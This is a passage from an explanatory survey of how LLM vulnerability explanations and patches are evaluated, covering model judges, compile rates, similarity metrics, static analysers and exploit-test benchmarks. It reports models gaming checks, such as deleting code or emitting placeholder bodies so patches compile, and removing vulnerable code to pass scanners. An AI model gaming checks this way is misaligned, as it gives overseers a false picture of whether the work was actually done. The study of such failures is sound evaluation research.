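Experts can also misjudge a model's explanation. Hu, Ahir and colleagues had two security experts check four models' explanations of 64 use-after-free flaws and their fixes. Claude Sonnet 5 appealed to outside knowledge, such as a known CVE, in 44% of its answers, and the experts judged 61% of these claims false. One example was its use of CVE-2019-6974 to explain a flaw in the Linux function `kvm_ioctl_create_device`. The researchers object that this CVE is a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free. But the public CVE record names that function and describes a reference-counting mistake that leads to a use-after-free.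 Sonnet 5 had the right CVE, though it also wrongly flagged the fixed version of the function.

### How often model judges get it right

Model judges are much cheaper than experts, and researchers use them to grade both explanations and patches, as 1Password did in its patching study. *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for a correct explanation. In that study, a model graded explanations for accuracy, clarity and usefulness in fixing the flaw, and its grades were close to those from manual review. More recent studies have found larger disagreements.

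Sun and colleagues tested a GPT-5.5 judge on 400 vulnerability reports by four models. For each flaw, the judge had a list of the essential lines of code and the conditions that trigger the flaw. A report passed if it cited all the lines and satisfied all the conditions, regardless of how it connected them. The table shows how often the judge agreed with human experts, and how often accepting every report would have agreed with them.

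| Model that wrote the reports | Accept every report | GPT-5.5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 56% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 40% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 73% |

The low figures in the first column mean that about half of the reports described something other than the flaw in question. The judge was a clear improvement, but it still disagreed with the experts on more than a quarter of the reports. When Sun and colleagues replaced its decisions with the experts', the ranking of the four models did not change. So the judge seems good enough to rank models, but not to decide whether a particular explanation is right. It was tested on detection reports and might do better or worse on patches.

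Some of the judge's errors may come from its reference lists of essential lines, which a model also wrote. Sun and colleagues checked 100 of these lists by hand and found that they contained, on average, 88% of the lines that the experts considered essential.

Hu, Ahir and colleagues tested three judges by planting errors in a model's reasoning. They had Sonnet 5 write its reasoning as a structured record, listing each pointer, what happens to its memory at each step, and the verdict. They then damaged the records in known ways, for example by deleting a step, and gave them to the judges. On use-after-free flaws, GPT-4.1 detected 16% of the added or missing steps, DeepSeek-V3 73% and Mistral Large all of them. But in some of the other tests, Mistral Large raised false alarms up to 26% of the time. A study's results could therefore depend heavily on which judge it uses.

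An ordinary program can do some of this checking without a model judge. VERA, a tool by Hu, Ahir and colleagues, compares the structured record with the source code, looks for contradictions, and uses a model only for the parts that require interpretation. In one case, Sonnet 5's record showed a pointer being set to null and used in the next step, yet marked the code as free of null-pointer errors. VERA caught the contradiction, but a model judge found no error and wrote that the analysis "correctly describes the bug".

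In 86.8% of the cases where VERA found an error, a judge reading the same model's free-form explanation reported none. That figure probably exaggerates how much the judge missed. The judge and VERA checked different texts, and a model may make mistakes when filling out a long form that it wouldn't make in prose. VERA also counts the omission of a relevant variable from the record as an error, though this doesn't necessarily make the explanation wrong.

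The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking result, that VERA found errors in the reasoning for right verdicts about as often as in the reasoning for wrong ones. The error rates differed by at most five percentage points on each of the six checks. Hu, Ahir and colleagues take this to mean that models are often right for the wrong reasons. It could also mean that many of the errors VERA counts have little to do with the verdict.

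### Training a judge

Another option is to train a model specifically for judging. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) does this for CoV-Eval, a benchmark of secure coding. Its VC-Judge checks whether a program written or repaired by a model contains a particular type of vulnerability, and does not grade explanations. This is easier than open-ended detection because the judge is given the type of vulnerability to look for.

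Mou and colleagues built VC-Judge by training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on three sets of labelled programs. Three master's students labelled 216 of the programs by hand, 531 came from CoV-Eval's own detection test, and the rest came from BigVul, the older dataset on which detection scores had proved misleading. They report that VC-Judge agrees with human experts better than general-purpose models do. They then used it to grade 20 models, including the version of Llama 3 8B they had trained it from. Claude 3 Sonnet did best at repair, with 66% of its programs judged free of the original flaw.

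That 66% doesn't measure how many of the repaired programs still worked. Patch C, which makes `parse_name` return before it parses anything, removes the overflow and would count as a success. CoV-Eval reports how well each model writes working code, but on a separate set of programming problems.

### What a good explanation is still useful for

Despite these problems, researchers have reason to score explanations as well as run exploits and tests, because somebody usually has to understand a report before acting on it. Mamede, Campos and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports* that most developers can't use the technical output of existing analysis tools, so they have to wait for security specialists to fix the flaws. A clear and correct explanation would let more developers fix flaws themselves.

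Explanations can also reveal problems that the available tests miss. Patch B, which rejects only names of exactly 200 bytes, passed all three checks. But a reviewer who has read that any name over 64 bytes overflows the buffer can see that the patch is incomplete. A sanitizer would have missed Lunary's permission flaw, but a reviewer could learn from an explanation that the code never checks who owns the project.

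A specific explanation also gives the reviewer something to test. To find out which of the two explanations of `parse_name` is right, a reviewer could build the program with a sanitizer and send it two names, one of 1 byte and one of 65 bytes. Only the 65-byte name would trigger an error.

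## Checks that do not run the program: compiling, static analysis and similarity to the human fix

Running a patched program requires the whole program, and many vulnerability datasets don't include it. BigVul, for example, contains the vulnerable and fixed versions of single functions, with no tests and no known attack. A researcher can still compile a patch for such a function, compare it with the developer's fix, or scan it with a static analysis tool.

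Running the program would take far more work than these checks. Someone would have to rebuild each project as it stood when it was vulnerable, which often fails because old dependencies are broken or gone (Frontzkowski, Iannone and Scandariato, 2026, *Two Views, One Fix*). The Java benchmark Vul4J includes 79 of the 912 vulnerabilities its makers analysed. Only 68 of the 79 compiled when Hu, Li and colleagues later tried them.

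Frontzkowski and colleagues compared 24 repair systems and found that half relied at least partly on similarity to the developer's fix. Eleven of the systems were models trained for repair, and none of their original papers reported running tests or exploits on C or C++ patches.

### Making a lone function compile

A function taken out of its project rarely compiles, because it uses types, constants and other functions that the project defines elsewhere. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, work around this with stub injection. Their harness invents a declaration, or stub, for each name the compiler doesn't recognise. Suppose a model repairs `parse_name`, the function with the 64-byte buffer, like this:

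```c
int parse_name(const char *data, unsigned char n)
{
    char buf[64];
    if (n > MAX_NAME) return -1;
    memcpy(buf, data, n);
    return handle_name(buf, n);
}
```

The harness then takes these steps:

1. It puts the standard headers, which declare `memcpy`, and some common type names in front of the function.
2. It runs the GCC compiler in a mode that checks the code without producing a program.
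3. GCC reports that it doesn't recognise `MAX_NAME` or `handle_name`.
4. The harness adds `int MAX_NAME;` and `int handle_name(...);`, where the dots allow any arguments.
5. It runs GCC again, and GCC accepts the code.

The harness runs up to six rounds of this. If the code uses an unknown type, the harness makes it a pointer to an invented structure and adds fields to that structure as GCC reports them missing. If an error remains that no stub can fix, the patch fails.

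The harness accepts the patch even if the model made up `MAX_NAME` and the patch would not compile in its own project. It also accepts the patch if the project defines `MAX_NAME` as 256, which means the new line never rejects anything and the overflow remains.

### What the compile rate depends on

Nepal and colleagues took 203 vulnerable functions from BigVul, 29 from each of seven CWE categories, and gave them to three small open models: CodeGen-350M and two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each model received three prompts per function and answered each prompt five times, which produced 9,135 patches. Of these, 372 (4%) compiled with GCC.

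The models had written malformed code in only about a fifth of the failures. About 64% of the failures came from the test setup, mostly because project context was missing. Stubs can't always replace that context. For example, an invented variable can't stand in for a macro that expands into the start of a loop.

BigVul accounts for 15–19% of all failures (already counted in the 64%) because its makers' processing stripped the return type from some functions. If this had happened to `parse_name`, its first line would read `parse_name(const char *data, unsigned char n)`, without the `int`. A model that copied this line would produce a patch that GCC rejects. In at least 96% of failures of this type, the code the model received already lacked the return type.

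If all the setup failures disappeared and those patches had no other errors, each model's compile rate would rise from 3–5% to about 66%. The real figure would probably be lower, because Nepal and colleagues assigned only one cause to each failure and some may have had several.

The compiler's settings also made a large difference. The original C standard of 1989 allows functions with no return type and calls to undeclared functions, but GCC's current default settings don't. Nepal and colleagues rechecked exactly the same patches under the 1989 rules:

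| Model | Compile rate, default settings | Compile rate, 1989 rules |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 5.45% | 10.25% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 3.45% | 8.83% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 3.32% | 8.90% |

This one setting multiplied the compile rate by between 1.8 and 2.7, a range that includes a separate run on 70 of the functions. No patch that had passed before the change failed after it. The setting also reversed the order of the two DeepSeek models, which had been only about four patches apart. Nepal and colleagues point out that papers rarely state their compiler settings, so readers can't tell whether two published compile rates are comparable.

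They also argue that compile rate barely changes when patches improve. On the 70-function subset, they doubled the maximum answer length, and the share of answers that broke off in the middle of a function fell from 33–48% to 16–18%. Compile rates rose by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, although for one model this was an increase of a third, from 4.0% to 5.3%. Most of the newly complete answers still didn't compile.

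### Raising the rate without repairing anything

A model can make code compile by deleting the lines that cause errors. Nepal and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B its failed patches and GCC's error messages, and asked it to try again. Over three rounds, the share of functions that compiled rose from 3.9% (8 functions) to 9.4% (19), while the patches became less similar to the developers' fixes.

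Some of the newly accepted patches contained no repair. In one, the model replaced the whole function with a structure that held only the comment "your fields here". Nepal and colleagues found 14 patches of this kind, 12 of them from this model, so these patches may account for much of its gain. The researchers used keyword and length searches to choose which patches to read, so they may have missed others.

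The same thing can happen when the target is a clean report from a static analysis tool. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) examined techniques for making models write more secure code and found that the improvements came mainly from removing the vulnerable code or producing irrelevant output.

Compiling each patch inside its real project avoids the problems with stubs and missing return types, but compiling is still weak evidence that the patch works. Frontzkowski and colleagues compared five repair models on 81 vulnerabilities from Vul4C, a C and C++ benchmark with working projects, allowing 50 attempts per vulnerability. VulMaster produced a compiling patch for 40 of the 81, but only 9 had a patch that also passed the exploit test and the available functional tests. VulRepair, an older model, produced a compiling patch for only 28, but 12 had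 a patch that passed all of these tests. A difference of three vulnerabilities doesn't prove that VulRepair is better, but ranking the two by compile rate would have put VulMaster well ahead.

### Exact match

Exact match counts a patch as correct only if it is identical to the developer's fix, usually after some tidying. For example, *VulKey* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes spaces and comments before comparing. Its repair system generates 100 candidate patches per vulnerability and succeeds if any of them matches. It succeeded on 31.5% of the PrimeVul functions in the test, about three times GPT-5's score.

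The measure rejects many good patches. If the developer had repaired `parse_name` with `if (n > sizeof(buf)) return -1;`, patch A's `if (n > 64) return -1;` would fail, even though the two lines do the same thing.

Comparing a model's fix with the developer's probably favours models trained on fixes from the same dataset, because they can learn how the developers in that dataset tend to write them. Frontzkowski and colleagues' own model, GraphT5, matched the developer's fix for 23% of the functions in a test set drawn from BigVul and a similar collection, CVEfixes. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 8% and GPT-4o 5%. On PrimeVul, where the test functions are newer than the training functions, Gemini matched 9%, GPT-4o 8% and GraphT5 5%.

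GraphT5's large lead also disappeared when patches were judged by tests. On 35 Java vulnerabilities, Gemini produced a passing patch for 17, GraphT5 for 15 and GPT-4o for 14. The comparison is imperfect because the programming language changed, but it suggests that exact match greatly underrates general-purpose models.

Duplicates can inflate exact match, as they do detection scores. VulRepair's developers merged BigVul and CVEfixes without removing the overlap, so some test functions were also in the training data. When VulMaster's developers removed the duplicates and retrained VulRepair, its exact match fell from 44.2% to 10.2%, according to *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024).

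A match is good evidence that the patch is right, but only for the function being compared. In 23 of the 81 Vul4C vulnerabilities, the developers had to change more than one function. A model could reproduce one of those changes perfectly and still leave the program vulnerable, as Johnston would have if he had fixed the FreeBSD kernel but not the library.

### CodeBLEU

CodeBLEU gives partial credit for resembling the developer's fix. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, introduced it for code generation in general because they considered exact match too strict. It is a weighted average of four scores, each from 0 to 1:

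- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short sequences of tokens (words and symbols) the two texts share.
- A second version of this score gives keywords such as `int` and `return` five times the weight of other tokens.
- The syntax score compares the structure of the code, ignoring the names of variables and functions.
- The data-flow score compares where each variable gets its value.

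In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the four scores are 0.754, 0.749, 0.619 and 0.667. With equal weights, CodeBLEU is their average, 0.697.

The last score, for data flow, is included because a tiny change can break a program. Ren and colleagues show a function that should return `y`, the average of some numbers, but returns `x` instead. Its BLEU score is 0.95 and its syntax score is perfect, so only the data-flow score reflects the mistake.

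Comparing data flow wouldn't expose the flaw in patch B, which rejects only names of exactly 200 bytes. Patch B's check, `n == 200`, reads the same variable as patch A's `n > 64`, neither assigns anything, and the two lines have the same structure. If patch A is the reference, patch B should therefore get full or nearly full marks for syntax and data flow. It also shares most of patch A's tokens.

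Ren and colleagues found that CodeBLEU agreed with programmers' ratings better than BLEU or exact match did. But they were scoring whole functions that a model had written, translated or corrected. A security fix often changes only a line or two, so most of the score comes from code the model only had to copy.

Nepal and colleagues tested this by submitting all 203 vulnerable functions unchanged, as if they were repairs. These no-op patches averaged 0.775 on this measure, higher than any of the three models, which averaged between 0.46 and 0.68.

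CodeBLEU also ranked the models in the opposite order to compile rate, with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B first and CodeGen last. The compile rates were too close to support a firm ranking, but CodeGen's CodeBLEU score was clearly the lowest. This may be partly because CodeGen returned the code unchanged in only 7% of its patches, compared with 26–27% for the DeepSeek models, and unchanged copies tend to raise a model's average CodeBLEU score.

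Even a real edit can look like a fix but leave the vulnerability in place. Frontzkowski and colleagues describe a function in Kerberos, a widely used login system, that frees some memory but keeps the pointer to it, so a second call frees the same memory again (a double free). VulMaster added a branch that returns an error if the pointer is already null. That is a common safety check, but the pointer isn't null on the second call, so the program skips the new branch and the double free still happens.

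### Scoring only the edited lines

Nepal and colleagues tried to solve the copying problem with a measure called diff_F1, which ignores unchanged lines. It compares the lines the model added with those the developer added, and does the same for removed lines. Each comparison gives an F1 score of 2*m*/(*a* + *b*), the same formula as for ROUGE, where the two sets of lines contain *a* and *b* tokens and have *m* in common. The final score averages the two F1 scores, leaving out either one if the developer made no changes of that type.

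Suppose the developer fixed `parse_name` with patch A, adding `if (n > 64) return -1;` and removing nothing. That line has 10 tokens: `if`, `(`, `n`, `>`, `64`, `)`, `return`, `-`, `1` and `;`. The table scores patches B, C and D from the first section, along with a new patch E that puts the original copy and return inside an `if` block:

```c
    if (n <= sizeof buf) {
        memcpy(buf, data, n);
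        return handle_name(buf, n);
    }
    return -1;
```

| Patch | Tokens added | Shared with the fix | diff_F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: rejects only 200 | 11 | 8 | 0.76 | no |
| C: returns before parsing | 3 | 2 | 0.31 | no |
| D: changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| E: copies only if the name fits | 31 | 8 | 0.39 | yes |

The no-op patch now gets zero. But patch E, the only correct one of the four, scores about half as much as patch B and only slightly more than patch C. Moving the two original lines into the block changes their indentation, so the comparison treats them as new lines that the developer didn't write.

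Nepal and colleagues found similar problems on their 203 functions. They built several kinds of useless patch from each function and compared the average scores with those of the models:

| Output | diff_F1 |
|---|---|
| Function unchanged | 0 |
| Whole function switched off with `#if 0` | 0.03 |
| Empty body with a placeholder comment | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.21 |
| Body that only returns zero | 0.22 |
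| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.28 |

A function body that only returns zero scores higher than the largest model's patches. According to Nepal and colleagues, this is probably because a patch that deletes nearly everything gets credit for deleting the lines the developer removed. One of the useless patches from the compiler-feedback experiment, which switched off part of a function, scored 0.48.

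The models' order also depends mostly on how often they returned the code unchanged. Without the unchanged copies, their scores are 0.30 for CodeGen, 0.31 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 0.28 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Nepal and colleagues didn't compare diff_F1 with human judgements, and they recommend it only as a preliminary screen. A score of zero usually means the patch changed nothing or had nothing in common with the developer's edit, which is a reason to inspect the patch but doesn't prove it is wrong.

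### Which results would hold for larger models

The three models are small and date from early 2024 or before, and a current model would presumably write far more patches that compile. But no model wrote the unchanged function that scores 0.775 on CodeBLEU or the body that only returns zero and scores 0.22 on diff_F1, so those two scores would be the same with newer models.

The compiler-settings experiment also kept the patches the same, so it shows that a setting alone can change the compile rate. The effect could be larger or smaller for other models. Much of it may come from return types missing in BigVul, which a better model might notice and restore.

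For the same reason, the 64% figure may not hold for other models. Nepal and colleagues argue that it should, because it varied by less than one percentage point between models of very different sizes. But all three models were weak, and a stronger one might repair the damaged first line or avoid relying on names it can't see. The feedback experiment is the least certain to generalise, since it involved few compiling patches and two versions of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it does show that deleting code can raise the compile rate.

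### Static analysis tools as a security check

A static analysis tool may not be able to tell whether a patch worked. Nepal and colleagues ran one, Semgrep, on 9,131 of their patches, leaving out four that were almost empty, and it reported no vulnerabilities in any of the 9,131.

Semgrep's lack of warnings can't mean that the models had fixed every flaw, because most of the patches didn't compile and many did nothing. Nepal and colleagues explain that Semgrep reports no vulnerabilities in code it can't parse, and it couldn't parse most of the patches. Its default rules also cover few of the weaknesses in the test. The researchers drew no conclusions about security from the result.

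In the repair experiment for SecureMind, the framework behind the reasoning scores in the previous section, Wang and colleagues first use CodeQL to check each patch's syntax and look for remaining or new bugs. They then run tests that the project's developers wrote after fixing the vulnerability. The need for these tests limited the experiment to 31 samples. Their stated criterion for a successful repair includes the syntax check and the tests, but does not mention whether CodeQL found bugs.

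A clean report from a static analyser is weak evidence that a patch worked. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) points out that rule-based analysers find only what their rules describe, and cites an older test in which six C analysers missed between 47% and 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities.

Tang, Zhang and Cai ran the largest recent test in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), using three tools on 20,000 vulnerable and fixed versions of C and C++ code. They counted a version as flagged if the tool reported anything in the files they scored, all of which had been changed in a commit.

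| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Apart from the 2024 release of Infer, the tools flagged fixed code at least as often as vulnerable code, so a clean report is almost no help in telling which version was scanned. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this count is crude, because a warning can be about another real bug in the same file. For some vulnerable versions, the scored files also didn't include the one that the developers later repaired.

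They looked into individual cases to find out why a tool might report nothing:

- The tool may not have read the code. Infer reported success on a version of QEMU, a program that emulates other computers, after an attempt that recorded no source files.
- It may have read only part of the code. Semgrep reported success in all 20,000 cases, but in 79% of those that Tang and colleagues scored, its logs contained parsing errors or rules that had run out of time.
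- It may have no rule for the flaw. BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, accepted connections from devices that the user hadn't paired, and neither of the CodeQL authentication queries that the researchers examined covers a missing check of this kind.
- It may lose track of the flaw. In Nagios, a monitoring program, one function could pass a null pointer to others that then tried to use it. Tang and colleagues ran one of CodeQL's null-pointer queries on those functions, and it found nothing because it doesn't follow a null value from one function into another.

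A correct patch can also leave a warning in place. In HAProxy, software that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow in both the vulnerable and the fixed version. The developers had not changed that line because they were fixing how the program handled an empty header. An automatic check that rejected any patch with a remaining warning would have rejected their fix.

The most informative result is a warning about the flaw itself that appears on the original code and disappears after the patch. Even then, the model may have deleted the code that caused the warning. The same weakness affects studies that use these tools to grade newly written code. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that they overstated the share of code that was both secure and working by a factor of 7.4 to 21.6, partly because code that didn't work often counted as secure.

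### Using the cheap checks as filters

These checks are more useful for rejecting patches than for approving them. A patch that doesn't compile in its own project can't fix anything, as long as the original code compiled there with the same settings. Comparing the patch with the original text finds patches that change nothing, and would have removed about a quarter of the DeepSeek models' output before anyone compiled it. A new warning from a static analysis tool is worth reading, since the patch may have introduced a flaw.

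Nepal and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes compile rates also name the exact compiler and harness. They suggest reporting similarity scores alongside those of an unchanged copy and at least one useless patch, so that readers can see whether a model does better than either.

For `parse_name`, the text comparison would rule out patch D. Patches A, B and C all differ from the original and compile, so choosing between them requires running the program.

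## Running the program: functional tests and exploit tests

To test a patch by running it, a researcher needs a working copy of the vulnerable program, an attack that succeeds against it, and the project's functional tests. A careful test has seven steps, each of which guards against a particular error:

1. Build the vulnerable version in a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and everything it depends on. For VulnRepairEval, Wang and colleagues use the last version before the developers' fix. A later version might already contain the fix, and a different version of some library might stop the attack regardless of the patch.
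2. Run the attack on the unpatched program and confirm that it works. Otherwise even a no-op patch would pass. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreRepair*, had to drop 5 of the 40 vulnerabilities in a C and C++ benchmark because the exploit tests passed before anyone had patched anything.
3. Apply the patch. Models often get the line numbers in a patch file slightly wrong, so Wang and colleagues try a strict tool first and then one that tolerates small offsets. This keeps some clerical mistakes from counting as failed repairs.
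4. Rebuild the program and restart any servers, or the tests will run the old code. Rebuilding also catches patches that don't compile. That matters less in Python, and *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, reports no compile rate for this reason.
5. Replay the attack. Le and colleagues do this ten times because some flaws depend on timing. If an attack works on 30% of runs, a no-op patch has a 70% chance of surviving one replay but only a 3% chance of surviving ten (0.7¹⁰).
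6. Run the functional tests. These catch patches like C, which stops the attack by making the function useless. Some tests occasionally fail for no reason and could reject a good patch, so Zhang and colleagues ran each of BountyBench's tests several times and fixed or removed the unreliable ones.
7. Put the developers' own fix through the same steps. If it fails, the fault may lie in the tests or the container, and a model's failure would mean little. Le and colleagues did this before testing any models and kept only the cases where the developers' fix passed everything.

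### Why functional tests alone say little about security

Patch D, the no-op patch, passed the functional tests for `parse_name` because the vulnerable program already passed them. The same happens in real projects, where the tests were written before the flaw was discovered. If a study used only these tests, a repair tool that returned every file unchanged would score 100%.

The tests for Lunary, the platform with the permission flaw, cover logging in, registering, and managing projects. They passed on the vulnerable version because none of them involved deleting another user's project.

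Functional tests are still necessary, and they sometimes catch security mistakes. *PATCHEVAL* gives an example from a toolkit for the monitoring system Prometheus (CVE-2022-46146). The toolkit cached each login result under a key that joined the username, the stored password hash and the typed password without a separator, so two different logins could produce the same key. The developers added a separator.

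A model removed the typed password from the key instead. Its patch stopped the known attack but failed a functional test that logs in as "alice" with the right password and then with a wrong one. With this patch, both logins have the same key, so after one correct login the program would presumably accept any password for alice.

### VulnRepairEval

VulnRepairEval, from September 2025, counts a patch as successful if the original attack works before the patch and fails after it. The benchmark is small because working attacks are hard to find. Wang and colleagues started with 448 CVEs in Python projects, found runnable attack code for 109, and ended up with 23 CVEs dating from 2017 to 2024.

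Twelve models each received the vulnerable files, without a description of the flaw, and were asked for a patch. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, fixing 5 of the 23 vulnerabilities (21.7%). DeepSeek-R1 fixed 4, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 3, and four models fixed none. Altogether, 20 of the 276 attempts succeeded (7%).

Thirteen of those 20 successes came from three CVEs, all involving unsafe loading of YAML, a format for configuration files. Fixing at least one of these required only replacing a dangerous function with a safer one. No model fixed any of 15 other CVEs. The scores are also imprecise because there are so few tasks. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 23 is about 10% to 42%.

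Wang and colleagues examined the failures of six reasoning models. In 138 attempts, the models missed the flaw 92 times, wrote a faulty patch 32 times, and succeeded 14 times. Some of the misses came from a different assessment of severity. DeepSeek-R1, for example, identified that one program's text-matching rule could take a very long time to run, but rated the risk too low to justify a patch.

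Some of the faulty patches had formatting errors. For CVE-2022-21797, which lets an attacker run code, three models found the flaw, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed it. An OpenAI model left out the line numbers, so its patch couldn't be applied. Patches that applied cleanly could also fail to fix the flaw. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 13 patches that applied cleanly, more than any other model, but it fixed only two CVEs.

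Hints made little difference. Telling the models the type of vulnerability helped two of them slightly and made DeepSeek-V3 worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or including an example of a correct patch had almost no effect overall.

Wang and colleagues also ran eight of the models in SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model explore the code and revise its work over several steps. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 3 to 6 (26.1%), higher than Gemini's headline result, mainly because it overlooked far fewer flaws. But DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 4 to 1, and the total for all eight models rose only from 11 to 13. Wang and colleagues write that most of the models improved, but in their table, three improved, three stayed the same and two got worse.

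These scores would probably be lower if the benchmark also required functional tests. Its rule would count Patch C as a success, and might also count a patch that stopped the program from starting. Wang and colleagues call the failure of the attack "necessary, not sufficient".

### PatchEval

*PATCHEVAL* introduced PatchEval, a set of 1,000 CVEs in Go, JavaScript and Python, in November 2025. Its makers removed unrelated edits from each developer's fix, then spent up to two hours per attempt trying to build a working exploit test for each flaw. They succeeded for 192 of the 442 CVEs that already had a public test or attack, and for 38 of the other 558. The resulting 230 runnable tasks therefore overrepresent flaws that are easy to reproduce.

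In the main experiment, each model got one attempt per CVE. It received the vulnerable function, a description of the flaw, its CWE, and an example of a similar fix. The table shows some of these results, along with results for agents that had to find the vulnerable function themselves.

| System | Passed exploit test | Passed exploit and functional tests | Passed both, location withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
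| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 52 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 44 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 43 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 41 | – |
| o3 | 42 | 40 | – |
| SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 53 | 32 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 49 | 43 |
| Claude Code with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 | 43 | 29 |

The best result was 53 of 230 CVEs fixed, or 23.0%. Agents didn't always help. Gemini did slightly better in SWE-agent than on its own but worse in the other two agents. DeepSeek-R1 fixed only 6 CVEs in Claude Code, but 218 of its 224 failures were timeouts, so that score is weak evidence of its ability to repair code.

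The 13 systems fixed different flaws. Together they fixed 98 of the CVEs, but only five were fixed by all 13. The systems' average success rate was 33% when the developers' fix changed at most five lines and 8% when it changed more than 20. No system fixed any of the seven flaws that required changes to more than two files.

Across the 13 systems in the main experiment, 638 patches passed the exploit test, but 81 of these (13%) failed the functional tests. DeepSeek-V3 had 12 such patches, enough to drop it from second place among the ten models to a tie for fourth. Tran and colleagues found that only 176 of the 230 tasks have functional tests, so the true number of harmful patches may be higher. *PATCHEVAL* doesn't report how many patches passed the functional tests but failed the exploit test, which would include any no-op patches.

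PatchEval also had two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, judge patches without running them. The judges agreed with the test results 76–81% of the time, but a judge that rejected every patch would have done about as well, because 77–81% of the patches had failed the tests. In one case, a judge approved a patch for Grafana, a program for displaying data, that didn't compile.

Test results can be wrong too. *PATCHEVAL* warns that a patch may pass both kinds of test without fixing the vulnerability because the tests cover only part of the program's behaviour. Its makers checked by hand that the tests reached the vulnerable code, but acknowledge that this can't guarantee complete coverage.

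### Why BountyBench's scores are so high

BountyBench, from May 2025, has a Patch task with 40 vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Codex CLI fixed 90% of them with either o3 or o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fixed 87.5%. A better model can't explain the difference from PatchEval, where o3 fixed only 17%. The tasks themselves are very different:

| | VulnRepairEval | PatchEval, main experiment | BountyBench Patch |
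|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 23 | 230 | 40 |
| Description of the flaw | no | yes | yes |
| Can the model run the program? | no, except in an agent | only in an agent | yes |
| Attempts | 1 | 1 | up to 3 |
| Checks | exploit test | exploit and functional tests | exploit test, functional tests and server health |
| Best score | 21.7% | 23.0% | 90% |

When BountyBench's agents patch a flaw, they don't have to find it first. Failure to find the flaw was the main cause of failure in VulnRepairEval. In Lunary, an agent fixed a missing permission check by adding `and org_id = $orgId` to one database command, so that it deletes a project only if the project belongs to the user's organisation. The same Codex and Claude Code agents succeeded only 5–12.5% of the time on BountyBench's Detect task, where they had to find a flaw themselves.

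*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) found a similar gap with a newer model. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 82.3% of vulnerabilities when it had a working attack and a crash log, but its success rate fell to 19.2% when it had to do the whole job, starting with finding the flaw.

Extra attempts also raise an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, since an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

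But these advantages don't fully explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' simpler agents had them too and fixed only 35–60%. With o3, the simple agent fixed 35% and Codex CLI fixed 90%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI and Claude Code did better because they have special tools for reading and editing code, while the simple agents had only a command line.

BountyBench's checks may also be easier to pass. Each flaw has one exploit, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could pass their hand-written tests while breaking something else or leaving part of the flaw unfixed. Many of PatchEval's exploit tests come from the developers' own fixes, and such tests may require the program to respond exactly as the developers intended. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 90%.

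### Results from 2026

Scores on PatchEval have risen sharply since its release. The table compares general-purpose coding agents with systems that researchers built specifically for repair.

| Study | Tasks | General-purpose agents | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PATCHEVAL*, November 2025 | 230 | 19–23% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | – |
| *ContraFix*, May 2026 | 225 | 36–38% (GPT-5) | 74% (GPT-5) |
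| Tran and colleagues, October 2026 | 169 | 34% (GPT-5.6-Luna), 44% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 40% (GPT-5.6-Luna), 72% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) |
| *EviRepair*, October 2026 | 230 | 70–72% (average of three models) | 79% (average of three models) |

*EviRepair* (2026) has the highest scores. It used three models, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, and two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenCode. None of these studies used the most capable models of late 2026, which might score higher.

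The rows aren't directly comparable, because the studies gave their agents different information. Tran and colleagues revealed where the flaw was but withheld the description, the CWE and the exploit test, to simulate a developer fixing a new flaw before anyone has fully analysed it. The missing information may be why Codex did so much worse in their study than in *EviRepair*.

*ContraFix* (2026) describes a system that uses test results to improve its patches. Such feedback can raise scores a great deal. In PatchEval's original experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 52 successful repairs to 122 after up to five rounds of feedback, and to 134 after ten. A developer with a working exploit could use the same method, but the exploit test would no longer be an independent check, because the model can keep changing its patch until the patch passes.

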